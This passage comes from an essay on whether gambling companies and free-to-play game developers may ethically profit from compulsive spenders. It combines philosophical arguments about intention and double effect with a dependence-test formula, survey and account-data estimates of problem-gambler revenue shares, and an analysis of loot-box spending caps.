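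Instead of that test, Kamm uses three signs of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People who intend something look for ways to bring it about, try another way if one fails, and avoid plans that conflict with it. The club's committee shows none of these signs as long as it doesn't offer the three drinkers a discount whenever they cut down, and it would help them stop if they wanted to. A casino clearly shows the first two if it sends vouchers to a heavy gambler who has stayed away for two weeks, then phones when the vouchers don't work.

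The third means that a business can use Kamm's excuse only if it is willing to lose the revenue. Kamm developed the excuse for a case in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can turn it onto a side track that loops back toward the five, and it will stop only because it hits one person on the loop. Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the trolley because it will hit that person, and may then consistently try to push them out of the way. But a bystander who could save the person and didn't would be intending the collision. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, agrees that the bystander would have to free the person, even if the five then die, and for that reason doubts that turning the trolley was permissible. By the same reasoning, the committee has to help the three drinkers if it can, even if the bar closes.

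The excuse also depends on what the business is for. Kamm's host wants to have fun, and the guests' help removes an obstacle to that. Liao objects that the trolley case doesn't work this way, because the bystander wants to stop the trolley from hitting the five at all, not merely from hitting them from the front, and the collision with the one person is a means to that goal. The club is like Kamm's host, since it runs its bar so that people can meet and the drinkers' money removes an obstacle to that. But most companies face Liao's objection. A casino owner, for example, usually wants the money itself, and the gamblers' losses provide it.

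Liao doubts that the excuse is worth much even when it applies. In one example, a party guest's mortal enemy asks for a tray of nuts. The guest notices that the enemy is fatally allergic to them and passes the tray. The guest didn't look for a way to kill anyone and wouldn't try again if this failed, but clearly intends the death. The absence of Bratman's first two signs is therefore weak evidence that a harm was unintended.

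In another of Liao's examples, someone invites a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant because the friend will insist on paying. Liao argues that even if the host is prepared to pay and at first refuses the offer, the host is still treating the friend as a "walking check book". A committee that relies on three people's drinking to balance its budget treats them in much the same way, and the drinking hurts them. In the trolley case, Liao concludes that being committed to preventing the harm at best lessens the offence. This seems right for businesses too. A firm that profits from compulsive spending without encouraging it deserves less blame than one that encourages it, but it still has to justify the harm.

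### Does intention matter at all?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask what the owner intends. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot asking whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. An adviser who believed in double effect would have to say that it depends on whether he intends to destroy the facility or to kill the children. "What a queer performance this would be!" Thomson wrote, in a passage quoted by McMahan. In her view, whether he may drop the bombs depends only on facts about the world, such as what the bombs will do. Thomson also described a doctor who dislikes a dying patient and enjoys giving the dose of painkiller that will end the patient's life. The doctor has a serious moral fault, but the patient should not have to wait for a kinder doctor to give the dose.

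Arguments about intention can also be circular. Research by Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone might say that a bystander who diverts a trolley onto a workman intends his death if the aim is to save a rare wildflower, but merely foresees it if the aim is to save five people. Critics of casinos may likewise call the harm intended because they have already decided that it is wrong.

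In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon explains why it is tempting to give intention too much weight. People use moral principles to decide what to do, and afterwards to judge how someone else decided. Looking back, one can say that the terror bomber reasoned badly because he thought frightening the public was a good enough reason to kill civilians. But the raid is wrong because frightening the public does not justify killing civilians, which is true whatever he intended.

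On this view, the question is whether anything justifies an exception to the rule against knowingly ruining people. The owner's defence and the critic's attack on it are both irrelevant, but much of the complaint survives. Scanlon discusses a patient who will die without a certain medicine. A hospital may give the medicine to five other people who need it just as badly, but it may not withhold the medicine so that the patient dies and five people get his organs. Scanlon argues that other people's gain from a patient's death does not create an exception to the duty to treat him. If the same is true of gamblers, the money a casino earns from their ruin cannot count as a reason to let the ruin continue, even if it pays for everyone else's cheap hotel rooms. The argument from access would then fail whatever the owner intends.

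That may go too far, because Scanlon's explanation relies on each person's special claim to their own life and body. Money is different, since governments tax some people to help others and few voters think this resembles taking organs. Extending the principle to gambling revenue would need a further argument, which would be easier to make when people lose their homes or health than when they lose only savings.

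Scanlon also allows that intentions can matter indirectly when people rely on each other. It is wrong to let a friend confide a plan to run for office while secretly intending to run for the same post, because the friend would not have spoken if they had known. Someone playing a slot machine has no such understanding with the owner. But a gambler whose casino host asks after their children, remembers birthdays, and earns a bonus from their losses is acting on a false belief about whose interests the host serves, and has a legitimate complaint. According to Metapsychology's review of his later book *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon distinguishes an act's permissibility from its meaning. Customers may therefore have more reason to resent a firm that counts on their ruin than one that overlooks it, even if both do the same thing.

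McMahan replies to Thomson that defenders of double effect don't expect pilots to inspect their own minds. A pilot who already plans to bomb the facility in order to spread terror by killing the children can sensibly ask whether he may do it for that reason, and the answer is no. McMahan also argues that without intention it is hard to explain why terrorism differs from a just war that kills civilians. But he acknowledges that double effect is probably now a minority position among moral philosophers, so a critic of the casino would be unwise to rely on intention alone. It is safer to argue that the owner knowingly takes money from people the loss will ruin, and to ask what justifies it.

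### When software chose the design

The casino owner discussed so far is one person with one plan. In a company, different people may design a product, approve it and profit from it, and sometimes none of them chose the harmful feature.

An imaginary online casino tests a thousand small changes to its app. Software shows each version to some players and keeps the one that earns the most. One change adds a screen before players can withdraw their money, and revenue rises by 4%. Nearly all of the increase comes from people who meant to stop gambling but didn't. The designer, who thought the screen would prevent accidental withdrawals, didn't intend to keep anyone gambling. Neither did the engineer who built the testing system, who never saw the screen, or the directors, who saw only the revenue.

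Nobody foresaw the harm either, so none of them knowingly caused it. They may still have been careless. People who cannot stop gambling tend to bet a lot, so a company that tests changes and keeps the ones that raise revenue should expect some of the changes it keeps to work mainly on these gamblers. Running the tests without checking where the extra money comes from is careless in the same way as bombing a factory without checking who lives next door.

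Kamm's excuse doesn't cover this company, because it applies to people who do nothing extra to bring about the harm. The testing system searches for ways to raise revenue and replaces any version that stops working. Kamm treats this kind of behavior in a person as a sign of intention. The software intends nothing, but the people who run it set up the search, so their position is different from that of a committee that merely tolerates three heavy drinkers.

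McMahan's example of a military commander helps clarify whose intention counts. The commander has good reason to destroy a military facility, although the bombs will also destroy the hospital beside it. One pilot has proper motives but would probably miss. The other is highly skilled but wants to kill the children in the hospital to spread terror. McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot, even though that pilot will be acting wrongly. Similarly, a marketing manager's bad motives don't automatically make a director's decision wrong, and a director's innocence doesn't excuse the manager. But the commander has weighed the military gain against the deaths, and a director who sets a revenue target without asking who will pay it has made no such comparison.

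For the company as a whole, it is probably most practical to look at its plan, as Monge and Hsieh do. If next year's budget assumes the extra 4%, the company is relying on players who fail to stop, even if nobody there has put it that way. Calling this an intention stretches the word, but the directors are responsible for finding out about it.

Now suppose an analyst discovers where the money comes from and tells the directors, who keep the screen anyway. They foresee the harm, so even if it is only a side effect, they have to satisfy proportionality. On Quinn's version, they are deliberately keeping players in an activity that pays the company and that they know harms those players. On Kamm's, they are like a bystander who could free the person on the track and doesn't. Thomson would deny that the discovery affects permissibility, because she thinks an agent's beliefs are as irrelevant to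 it as intentions are. On her view, if keeping the screen is wrong now, it was wrong before anyone knew, and the discovery only makes the directors more blameworthy.

The directors might say they are keeping the screen for some other reason. Two cases from McMahan (1994) show why this could matter. A passer-by finds an injured stranger who will die without first aid, but helping carries a one-in-ten-thousand risk of catching a fatal disease. McMahan thinks she may refuse because of the risk. It is much worse if the risk doesn't deter her and she lets the stranger die because two of her friends need his organs. The directors would have a respectable reason if the extra screen protected players from thieves who break into their accounts. If all they stood to lose was the 4%, they would be more like the passer-by who wants the organs.

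Outsiders could often find out whether the company keeps its withdrawal screen to stop thieves or to make more money. The company could build a screen that checks the player's identity just as well without discouraging withdrawals. If the directors refuse to use it because it earns less, they can no longer say they are keeping the old screen to stop thieves.

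## How much gambling revenue comes from people it harms?

A director needs three figures to find out whether a gambling company relies on players who cannot stop: its revenue, its running costs, and how much revenue it would lose if the harm stopped. The dependence test is then a simple calculation. Outsiders rarely have all three, and most gambling research has tried to estimate only part of the third.

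### The dependence test as a calculation

A safeguard that stops harmful use of a service also removes some of its revenue. The service needs the harm to survive only if its yearly revenue covers its running costs before the safeguard but not after. If the remaining revenue still covers those costs, the service would survive without the harm, which only adds to its profit. If revenue didn't cover costs even before the safeguard, the service was already losing money, and somebody else, such as an investor, was paying to keep it open.

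Suppose a safeguard removes a fraction s of the harmful revenue and leaves everything else unchanged. Then:

R' = R × (1 − s × h)

Suppose a hypothetical online casino has annual revenue of $1.5 million and costs of $1 million, and 60% of its revenue, or $900,000, comes from harmful play. If a safeguard removed half of that $900,000, revenue would fall to $1.05 million and profit would fall from $500,000 to $50,000, so the casino could stay open. If the safeguard removed all of it, revenue would fall to $600,000, less than the casino's costs, and it would close.

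This casino can give up $500,000, or about 56% of its harmful revenue, before it starts losing money. Ending all of the harm would end everyone's access, but that doesn't excuse the owner for refusing to end half of it.

A high harm share alone doesn't prove that a business depends on harmful revenue. If the same casino cost only $500,000 to run, it could give up all its harmful revenue and still make $100,000. When a safeguard removes all the harmful revenue, a service loses money only if its harm share is larger than its profit margin, (R − C)/R. The margin is 33% for the first casino and 67% for the cheaper one. A business with a low harm share may still depend on harmful revenue, because a company with a 2% margin would start losing money if it gave up 3% of its revenue.

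Real safeguards may reduce revenue by less than the formula predicts, because a gambler who stops chasing losses may keep placing small bets. Revenue falls by more if customers who were never in trouble leave because they dislike being asked for bank statements. Costs also tend to fall when a company has fewer customers, so C should be the cost of running the safer service.

### Who counts as harmed

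Researchers can't check whether each bet harms someone, so they usually estimate what share of revenue comes from people with gambling problems. This is close to the share that comes from harmful bets, but not identical. It includes harmless spending by problem gamblers, such as a weekly lottery ticket bought by a man who is ruining himself on slot machines. It also leaves out harmful losses by people with too few problems to count as problem gamblers, such as a woman who once gambles away the gas money.

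Many of these studies use the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). Its nine answers are each scored from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always", so the highest possible score is 27. A score of 8 or more indicates problem gambling. People who score 3 to 7 are at "moderate risk" and may or may not have suffered bad consequences.

In Great Britain, 2.4% of adults scored 8 or more in 2025, according to the Gambling Commission's *Commission publishes third annual Gambling Survey for Great Britain* (2026). The Commission, the gambling regulator, surveys about 20,000 people a year, and the figure has been stable since 2023. A 2016 survey put it at 0.7%, LBC reported. The Commission warns against comparing the two because the methods differ, so the gap doesn't show that problem gambling has more than tripled. Campaigners concluded that the older surveys had missed many problem gamblers. If the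 campaigners are right, older estimates of how much problem gamblers spend are probably too low as well.

The Gambling Commission publishes no revenue share to compare with that 2.4%. When asked in January 2022 what percentage of casino revenue came from problem gamblers, it replied that it "does not hold data" on this for any gambling activity (*Casino revenue from problem gamblers*, 2022). Yet *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?* (Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Commission had tried to get such estimates from gambling companies in their annual statements, and that the companies' responses are confidential. The companies may have given no usable figures, or the Commission may not regard a company's estimate as data. Either way, the public has to rely on researchers, who mostly work from what gamblers tell them.

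### The Ontario diaries

Gamblers are unreliable at reporting their own losses. In a US national survey from the late 1990s, their answers implied that they had won $3 billion from casinos in a year when casinos took more than $20 billion from their customers. Williams and Wood (2007), in *The Proportion of Ontario Gambling Revenue Derived From Problem Gamblers*, tried to avoid this problem by having people write down their results every day.

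Problem gamblers made up 4.8% of adults in one Canadian province and provided about 36% of its gambling revenue, according to a survey begun in 2003 and diaries kept by gamblers. The survey team telephoned 6,654 adults and asked everyone who spent at least $9 a month on gambling the nine questions of the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). The team then asked 811 people to record for four weeks what they played, for how long, and how much they won or lost. The revenue estimate is based on the diaries of the 364 people who returned at least one week.

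The share was about 61% for gambling machines, 45% for horse racing, 32% for casino tables, 22% for bingo and raffles, and 18% for lotteries, instant tickets and sports betting.

Williams and Wood counted anyone with a score of 3 or more as a problem gambler. With the usual cutoff of 8, the group shrinks to 1% of adults and its share of revenue falls to about 19%, a figure based on only 32 diaries. In another estimate for Ontario, from Cardus' *Turning Aces into Assets*, problem gamblers are less than 2% of the population and account for up to 24% of spending.

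The 36% is uncertain because the telephone survey could not measure the number of problem gamblers precisely. The true share could be anywhere from 20% to 49%. A few very large wins and losses also distorted the averages, so the researchers tried two adjustments. When they capped the most extreme results, the diaries added up to 36% less than the province's actual gambling revenue. When they left out everyone who won or broke even, the total was 37% too high. But problem gamblers' share was about 36% both times, which suggests that the estimate doesn't depend much on how one treats the outliers.

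The provincial government owned most of this gambling, so it was both the regulator and the main beneficiary. Williams and Wood calculated that the $36 million put into prevention, treatment and research was 2.6% of the revenue from problem gamblers.

### British surveys

Orford, Wardle and Griffiths (2013), in *What proportion of gambling is problem gambling?*, used a 2010 household survey of 7,756 people in Britain. They found that problem gamblers might account for as much as 20–30% of the spending on certain games, including dog-race betting and fixed-odds betting terminals, the fast electronic machines in British betting shops. Moderate-risk gamblers might account for a further 10–20% of the spending on those games. Problem gamblers' share of National Lottery spending was only 1–2%.

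These figures may be too low, because for most games the survey capped recorded monthly spending at £501. It would have recorded a gambler who lost £4,000 in a month as losing £501.

Wardle and colleagues used a survey without that ceiling, drawing on an online panel of people who had bet on sports at least monthly before the pandemic. In the autumn of 2020, the 14.1% of bettors who scored 3 or more accounted for 43.5% of all the money bet and over 80% of the money bet on online casino games.

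Those figures aren't very stable. When the same panel described the winter before the pandemic, bettors scoring 3 or more were 13.1% of the sample and accounted for 28.5% of the money. Their share of spending on slot and fruit machines was about 40% in the winter and 84% in the autumn. A few people also had a large effect on the online casino figures, since at least one reported spending £100,000 or more in three months. Higher-scoring bettors' share of online casino spending exceeded their share of the players by more than 50 percentage points in the full sample, but by 21.5 points without the most extreme cases.

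The survey also mainly measured what people staked, which can be very different from what they lost. Someone who bets £10, wins £10 and then bets the winnings has staked £20 and lost nothing yet. A company's revenue is the money it keeps after paying winners, so a group's share of stakes is only a rough guide to the share of revenue that comes from it.

### What betting accounts can and can't show

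Online companies record every bet, so their data don't depend on gamblers' memories. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) covers 139,152 accounts at seven British operators in the year to June 2019. The top 1% of accounts by amount staked provided 37.4% of the operators' revenue and the top 5% provided 66.9%, while the bottom half provided about 0.5%.

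Account data do not show who is harmed, so none of these percentages can be treated as the share of revenue that comes from people harmed by gambling. Everyone in the top 1% staked more than £70,000 in the year, and they typically lost a few thousand pounds. A surgeon might not notice a loss of that size, while losing £300 could put a cleaner in serious trouble. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research in which only 7–12% of people who gambled above recommended limits were experiencing harm. Account data can also hide harm, because an operator sees only the bets on its own site, and a person who has accounts with five operators may look like a modest customer to each.

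*Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) describes a Finnish survey in which problem gamblers were 2.8% of the sample and accounted for 18.8% of spending. Half of all spending came from the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most. Only 29% of these heavy spenders were problem gamblers, although 46% of problem gamblers were heavy spenders.

The ideal study would combine account records with a screening questionnaire, as Tom, LaPlante and Shaffer did in 2014 for customers of the betting company bwin. According to Kesaite and colleagues, that study found that people with gambling problems provided over 70% of the revenue from online casino games. This is stronger evidence than a survey alone, because the losses were recorded rather than self-reported. But it covers only customers of one company whose accounts the researchers could match with survey answers. Casino games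 are also the kind of gambling in which other studies find the highest shares of revenue from people with gambling problems.

### Why the estimates differ

The World Health Organization's *Gambling* (2024) gives a much higher figure for gambling as a whole, stating that people who gamble at harmful levels generate around 60% of losses. The fact sheet takes this figure from another publication, and its key facts do not say which countries or games the figure covers or what score counts as harmful. The fact sheet also says that standardized global estimation of gambling harms "has been limited", so the 60% should not be taken as a measured world average.

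Whether 60% is plausible depends mainly on who counts as gambling at "harmful levels". GamblingHarm.org's *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers* describes a 2024 study for the state of Connecticut, which found that problem gamblers provided 21.5% of legal gambling revenue. When the researchers added people they classified as at risk, the share rose to over 70%. The 60% figure is far above most estimates for whole markets if "harmful levels" means a high score on a screening questionnaire, but it is within the range researchers have found if the term includes people at moderate risk.

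| Place and gamblers studied | Who is counted | Share of people | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, all gambling (Williams and Wood) | Score of 8 or more | 1% | 19% |
| Ontario, all gambling (Williams and Wood) | Score of 3 or more | 4.8% | 36% |
| Finland, all gambling (Kesaite and colleagues) | Problem gamblers | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Connecticut, legal gambling (GamblingHarm.org) | Problem gamblers | 1.8% | 21.5% |
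| Connecticut, legal gambling (GamblingHarm.org) | Problem and at-risk gamblers | 6.7% | Over 70% |
| Britain, regular sports bettors (Wardle and colleagues) | Score of 3 or more | 14.1% | 43.5% of stakes |

Problem gamblers, narrowly defined, account for about a fifth of gambling revenue in estimates from Ontario, Finland and Connecticut. Estimates that also include people at risk vary much more. Only some people in that wider group are being harmed, so the share of all gambling revenue that comes from people it harms probably lies between the narrow and wide estimates.

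The share of revenue that comes from problem gamblers varies between games, which an average for a whole market hides. In Connecticut, problem gamblers provided 12.4% of lottery revenue and 51% of sports betting revenue. A place where most people only buy lottery tickets will have a lower overall share than one full of slot machines, even if its slot machines are just as harmful. In Ontario in 2003, where sports betting was part of a government lottery business, its share was among the lowest of any game. The way a company sells a game may therefore matter as much as the game itself. Williams and Wood (2016), in *What Proportion of Gambling Revenue is Derived from Problem Gamblers?*, estimate that problem gamblers provide 15–50% of gambling revenue, depending on the place and the period.

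People misreport their gambling spending in both directions. Forrest and McHale note that when researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost there in the past month, only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. These errors would partly cancel out if they were random, but they may not be. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* found that the typical player estimated their deposits fairly accurately, and that people who deposited more were more likely to underestimate. If that pattern holds, surveys understate how much of the money comes from heavy gamblers.

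The estimates also depend on who answers the survey. Telephone surveys tend to miss problem gamblers, some of whom have lost their phone line or are in prison or treatment. Online panels that pay their members seem to attract too many problem gamblers. The true figure may therefore lie between a high estimate from an online panel and a low one from a telephone survey.

### Kindred's 3%

Kindred, an online gambling company whose brands include Unibet and 32Red, announced in June 2021 that it would earn no revenue from harmful gambling by 2023, according to SBC News' *Kindred edging back towards sustainability target with 3.3% in Q4 2022* (2023). It then reported its progress every quarter, publishing its own figure for the share of its revenue that came from harmful gambling.

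The share of Kindred Group's revenue that came from high-risk players fell very little between early 2022 and late 2023. It was 3.3% in the first quarter of 2022, rose to 3.8% in the third and returned to 3.3% at the end of the year, according to the company's *Kindred sees a sequential decrease in revenue from high risk players*. The chief executive, Henrik Tjärnström, said the company had "not seen the development needed" to meet its target. In the last quarter of 2023, the share was 3.1%, according to *Kindred's Journey towards Zero numbers demonstrate sustainable long-term progress*.

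Kindred deserves some credit for publishing numbers that showed it was missing its own target. But 3% is about a sixth of the lowest figures in the table, and most of the gap probably comes from how the company measured harm. In evidence to the British Parliament in February 2023, Kindred Group said its software uses customers' betting behaviour, financial data, age and location to sort them into four groups, from "no risk" to "high risk". The published share covers only the high-risk group. Kindred therefore counts revenue from medium-risk players as unharmful, whereas many academic studies include people at moderate risk.

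A questionnaire can cover all of a person's gambling, but Kindred's software has to infer a problem mainly from play on Kindred's own sites. Any problem gambler it fails to flag lowers the published share. Wardle and colleagues cite one estimate that problem gamblers provide 20% of online gambling profits in Britain. If that were also true of Kindred's revenue, the software would have to miss the gamblers who provide five-sixths of this money to produce a figure of about 3%. This could easily happen if the company reserved "high risk" for the most obvious cases.

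Part of the gap may be real. Kindred Group said it rejected about 7% of applicants because of signs of financial risk, and that more than 85% of its interventions reduced a player's risk. These are the company's own measurements, but a firm that turns away vulnerable customers should have fewer of them than the market as a whole. Kindred probably could never have reached a share of exactly zero, because software cannot detect risky play until some has happened, and by then the company has usually earned money from it.

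Kindred Group used its figure of 3% of revenue from high-risk players to answer critics who say that about 5% of customers, all problem gamblers, provide upwards of 80% of revenue. The figure contradicts that claim, but not Forrest and McHale's finding that 5% of accounts provided two-thirds of revenue. Kindred also told Parliament that revenue from higher-spending accounts could be less risky than revenue from lower-spending ones. That would make sense if its biggest customers were mostly rich, but the data would look the same if its software were bad at detecting trouble among people who spend a lot.

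The argument from access is weaker when only a small share of a company's revenue comes from harmful gambling. If that share were only 3% at Kindred, the company could give up all of that revenue and stay in business, as long as its profit margin was above 3%. Other customers' access would not depend on the harm. At 36%, the figure from Ontario, a typical company could not survive the loss, so the argument would at least be relevant, but using it would mean admitting that more than a third of the company's revenue came from people with gambling problems.

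### A comparison with alcohol

Alcohol companies also earn a large part of their revenue from people who drink far too much. In 2018 Bhattacharya and colleagues studied how much the industry in England depends on heavy drinking. Citing this work, Forrest and McHale note an important difference from gambling. Drinks companies can replace the revenue from heavy drinkers by persuading moderate drinkers to switch to more expensive brands with higher profit margins.

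A hypothetical pub sells 1,000 pints a week at £5 each, 300 of them to people whose drinking is damaging their health. If those 300 sales stopped, weekly revenue would fall from £5,000 to £3,500. But if everyone else switched to a better beer at £7, the pub would take in £4,900 without selling any moderate drinker an extra pint. Although the harm share was 30%, R' (£4,900) is only 2% below R (£5,000).

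A bookmaker can't easily replace what it earned from problem gamblers by selling other customers a premium product, because there is no premium version of a £5 bet on a horse at four to one. Forrest and McHale point out that a bet is defined by its odds, so additional spending has to come from higher stakes. The bookmaker therefore has to get other people to gamble more, which could harm some of them too.

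After 2020, the largest British operators began to withdraw from customers whose stakes and losses looked risky. The number of active accounts and bets increased, but the operators' revenue fell by about 16%, according to Gambling Commission figures that Forrest and McHale quote, so lighter gamblers did not make up the difference.

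## Do a few heavy spenders pay for everyone else's free games?

Most people who play free-to-play games never pay anything, whereas a bookmaker earns at least a little from most regular customers. The developer gives the game away and sells extras inside it, such as costumes, stronger characters or another try at a level. In some games only about 2% of players spend money, according to *Free-to-Play Games* (Alha, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2018). Yet *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) notes that mobile games, which mostly rely on these purchases, brought in more than 55% of the games industry's $188.8 billion revenue in 2025.

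### How a free game makes money

A company that sells a game for $60 gets $60 from an enthusiast who would have paid $500, and nothing from someone who would have paid only $5. A free game can earn a different amount from each. Alha, Koskinen and colleagues (2014), in *Free-to-Play Games*, give this as one of the model's two main attractions for developers. The other is that people who would never have bought the game can play it. When the shooter *Team Fortress 2* became free in 2011, four years after it went on sale, its revenue rose twelvefold.

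Once a game exists, an extra player costs the developer very little, so the developer can let people play for free. The players who do pay therefore mainly cover the cost of building and maintaining the game.

One of the most profitable extras is the loot box, an item players buy whose contents depend on chance. A player might pay for a box hoping for a rare character and get a common one. Loot boxes earned more than $15 billion in 2020, according to *What Makes Players Pay?* (Amano and Simonov, 2024). In slides for a conference that year, the researchers reported that about 58% of the highest-grossing mobile games had them.

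Players usually buy loot boxes with a game's own currency. *Life inside a video game* (Lo and Mora, 2026), a post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these currencies make it hard for players to track their spending. In the game that Amano and Simonov studied, players could often buy 12 coins for $8.10, and a box normally cost five coins. Someone who bought 12 coins could open two boxes and have two coins left, which is too few for a third box but a reason to buy more.

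The industry uses the term "whales" for the few players who provide most of the revenue. It argues in its defence that whales enjoy what they buy, and that their money lets millions of others play for free. Dreier, Wölfling and colleagues (2016), in *Free-to-play*, describe an elite of paying players who "co-finance all users". One manager told Alha, Koskinen and colleagues that developers try to get as much as possible from a small group, to "cover for the rest who don't pay for the game". The manager would have preferred to take a little from everyone, but knew of no way to do it.

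This defence has some theoretical support. In Miao and Jain's model (*Designing Loot Boxes*, 2024), a firm can reach more customers by selling random bundles than by charging fixed prices. A player who won't pay $20 for a costume might pay $3 for a chance of getting it. But Miao and Jain assume that buyers are rational, and critics of loot boxes doubt that the biggest buyers are.

### What players want from a loot box

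Amano and Simonov obtained complete records of a Japanese mobile puzzle game that ran from April 2015 to July 2019. About 2.5 million people tried it. Players connected gemstones of the same colour to fight computer opponents through 173 stages, which generally got harder. A player could take up to four characters into each stage, and rarer characters made winning easier. Players could get better characters from loot boxes, which they paid for with coins they had won in the game or bought with real money.

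Loot boxes provided 96% of the game's revenue, and 1.5% of players, about 37,000 people, provided 90% of it. Amano and Simonov call these players whales.

Whales vary widely in how much they spend. On average, a whale bought about 316 coins over the life of the game, which at 60 to 120 cents per coin comes to between $190 and $380. Many adults could easily afford that. But the biggest buyer bought almost 50,000 coins, which would have cost about $30,000 even at the lowest price. The 90% is therefore not the share that comes from harmed players.

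The benefit to everyone else is also easy to overstate. At least half of the 2.5 million players never got past stage 4, and at least half played only one session, though about a million reached stage 10.

A player might want a loot box because the character inside could help them win, or because opening it is exciting. In the simplest version of Amano and Simonov's model, the value of a box to someone who is about to play a stage is:

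V = a + b × (p₁ − p₀) − c

Here, a is the thrill of opening the box, b is how much the player cares about winning, p₁ and p₀ are the chances of winning with and without the box, and c is the burden of paying for it. The middle term, b × (p₁ − p₀), is the box's usefulness. The full model also counts later stages, because a good character stays useful.

Researchers can't observe a thrill directly, but they can observe how players react to luck. If people open boxes to win, a player who draws a rare character should be more likely to stop opening them and go back to the game than a player who has got equally far but draws a common one.

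Among ordinary players with weak collections, each extra point of rarity in the character they drew, on a scale from 0 to 6, made them 3.9 percentage points less likely to open another box. For whales with weak collections, the drop was only 1.3 points. Whales with strong collections showed no detectable reaction to what they drew, and after opening one box they opened another 83% of the time.

Boxes also become much less useful as the game goes on. Early on, one or two boxes raise the chance of winning by a percentage point, but near the end it takes 50 or 60. Players still kept opening them at about the same rate.

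Amano and Simonov estimated that thrill accounts for 97% of the value whales get from loot boxes, but only about 10% for everyone else. When they allowed tastes to vary within each group, the estimates were 93% and 34%.

This gap exists partly because whales play further into the game. At stage 5, thrill accounted for 78% of a box's value for whales and 6% for other players. By stage 50, it accounted for more than 90% for both groups. The 10% figure for ordinary players therefore reflects when most people quit as much as what they enjoy.

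Thrill isn't the same as harm, either. People pay to be frightened by horror films, and few critics think the cinema is exploiting them. Amano and Simonov acknowledge that they cannot separate the pleasure of suspense from addiction or poor self-control. In *Discussion* (2024), Ibnat, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, labels usefulness a benefit and thrill an injury. That goes further than the evidence supports, although Ibnat also asks how regulators should count enjoyment that may come from both healthy and unhealthy motives.

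These results come from a draft dated June 2024. The study was still a working paper in March 2025, when the Marketing Science Institute listed Amano and Simonov's latest version.

### What bans and spending caps would do

Some countries, including Belgium, have banned paid loot boxes. Amano and Simonov simulated a complete ban in the game they studied and found that ordinary players' enjoyment would fall by 25.4%, because they would lose a way to get better characters. Heavy spenders would enjoy the game about as much as before.

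It would be misleading for a developer to cite the 25.4% as the loss from protecting whales, because the simulated ban also removes the boxes that players open with coins they have won. When Amano and Simonov simulated a ban on only the boxes bought with real money, enjoyment of playing fell by 2.1% across all players, compared with 23.2% under the complete ban. Free players lose very little if the developer merely stops selling loot boxes, but the developer then earns nothing.

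The researchers therefore also simulated caps on each player's lifetime spending. The last column of the table shows the result of the dependence test, assuming the game's costs stay the same.

| Lifetime cap | Revenue the company keeps | Enjoyment of loot boxes that whales keep | Profit margin the game needs beforehand to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 24.3% | 84% | 75.7% |
| $300 | 62.2% | 98.3% | 37.8% |
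| $500 | 86.5% | 99.9% | 13.5% |

In the simulations, no ordinary player spent as much as $100, so the caps didn't affect them. The $500 cap reduced the company's revenue by 13.5% but reduced whales' enjoyment by only 0.1%, measured after subtracting the burden of paying. By the time whales had spent $500, further boxes were worth hardly more to them than the price.

The enjoyment figures assume that people's purchases reveal what they like. If some heavy spenders buy compulsively, the model overstates how much they enjoy loot boxes, and a cap could leave them better off. The simulations also assume that players don't anticipate the cap. Ibnat asks why reaching it wouldn't spoil the game for them.

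The revenue figures may be too optimistic. The main model assumes that all whales have the same tastes, although at least one real player spent tens of thousands of dollars. If a few such players provide more of the revenue than the model implies, a cap would cost the company more than the table suggests.

### Would the game survive?

Amano and Simonov leave out the cost of making the game, so their results can't show whether it depends on overspending. The number of coins sold implies that the game took in between $8 million and $16 million in just over four years. Suppose it took in $12 million. A $300 cap would have left about $7.5 million, and a $100 cap about $2.9 million. If the game cost $6 million to build and run, the company would still have made a profit with the $300 cap but a loss with the $100 cap. If it cost $9 million, only the $500 cap would have left a profit.

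The answer can also change after a game comes out. If $4 million of the $6 million went on development, that money has already been spent, and keeping the game open costs only $2 million. The company would then do better to keep it running even under a $100 cap, so nobody would lose access. But a company that expected such a cap might never have made the game, and then nobody could have played it.

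A cap is only a rough way to estimate what the game would earn without the harm, because it ignores what each player can afford. Another simulation comes closer to what critics object to. After opening one box, players, especially whales, were more inclined to open another immediately. When Amano and Simonov removed this effect from their model, revenue fell by 91%. If the effect is mostly compulsion, the game could hardly have survived without it. But the estimate may also include harmless habits, such as opening a week's boxes in one sitting, and the researchers caution that it doesn't identify a cause. Compulsion could therefore account for most of the game's revenue or very little of it.

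### Free players help to attract whales

Amano and Simonov also simulated a harder game. When they lowered the chance of winning by 10%, revenue more than doubled, because whales bought more boxes to get through. When they halved the chance of winning, revenue was 23 times as high. It is unclear, then, why the company didn't make the game harder.

Amano and Simonov suggest that the company held back because ordinary players would have left. These players played much less in the harder versions, and the total number of stages played fell by 19% in the slightly harder game and by 72% in the hardest one. Ordinary players bring in little money, but a popular game ranks higher in app stores, and people recommend it to their friends. Some of the newcomers turn out to be whales. Amano and Simonov did not measure how many whales free players attract, so their explanation is plausible, but the study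 doesn't show how large this effect is.

If they are right, free access helps generate the revenue that pays for it. The developer resembles a nightclub that lets some people in free so that others will pay to join them. The guests who get in free may enjoy themselves, and their enjoyment counts whatever the club's reasons, but the club can't describe their admission as pure generosity.

This also affects how seriously to take a warning that spending limits would end free play. A developer that needs a crowd would still have a reason to keep the game free under any cap that let it make enough money. But a cap reduces what the developer can earn from each whale, so the developer would probably spend less on attracting a crowd.

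It also weakens a defence based on double effect. A developer might say that it aims to give people free games, and that some players' ruin is an unfortunate side effect of funding them. That is hard to believe if the developer also gives the games away to find people who will spend heavily.

### Rich enthusiasts or people in trouble?

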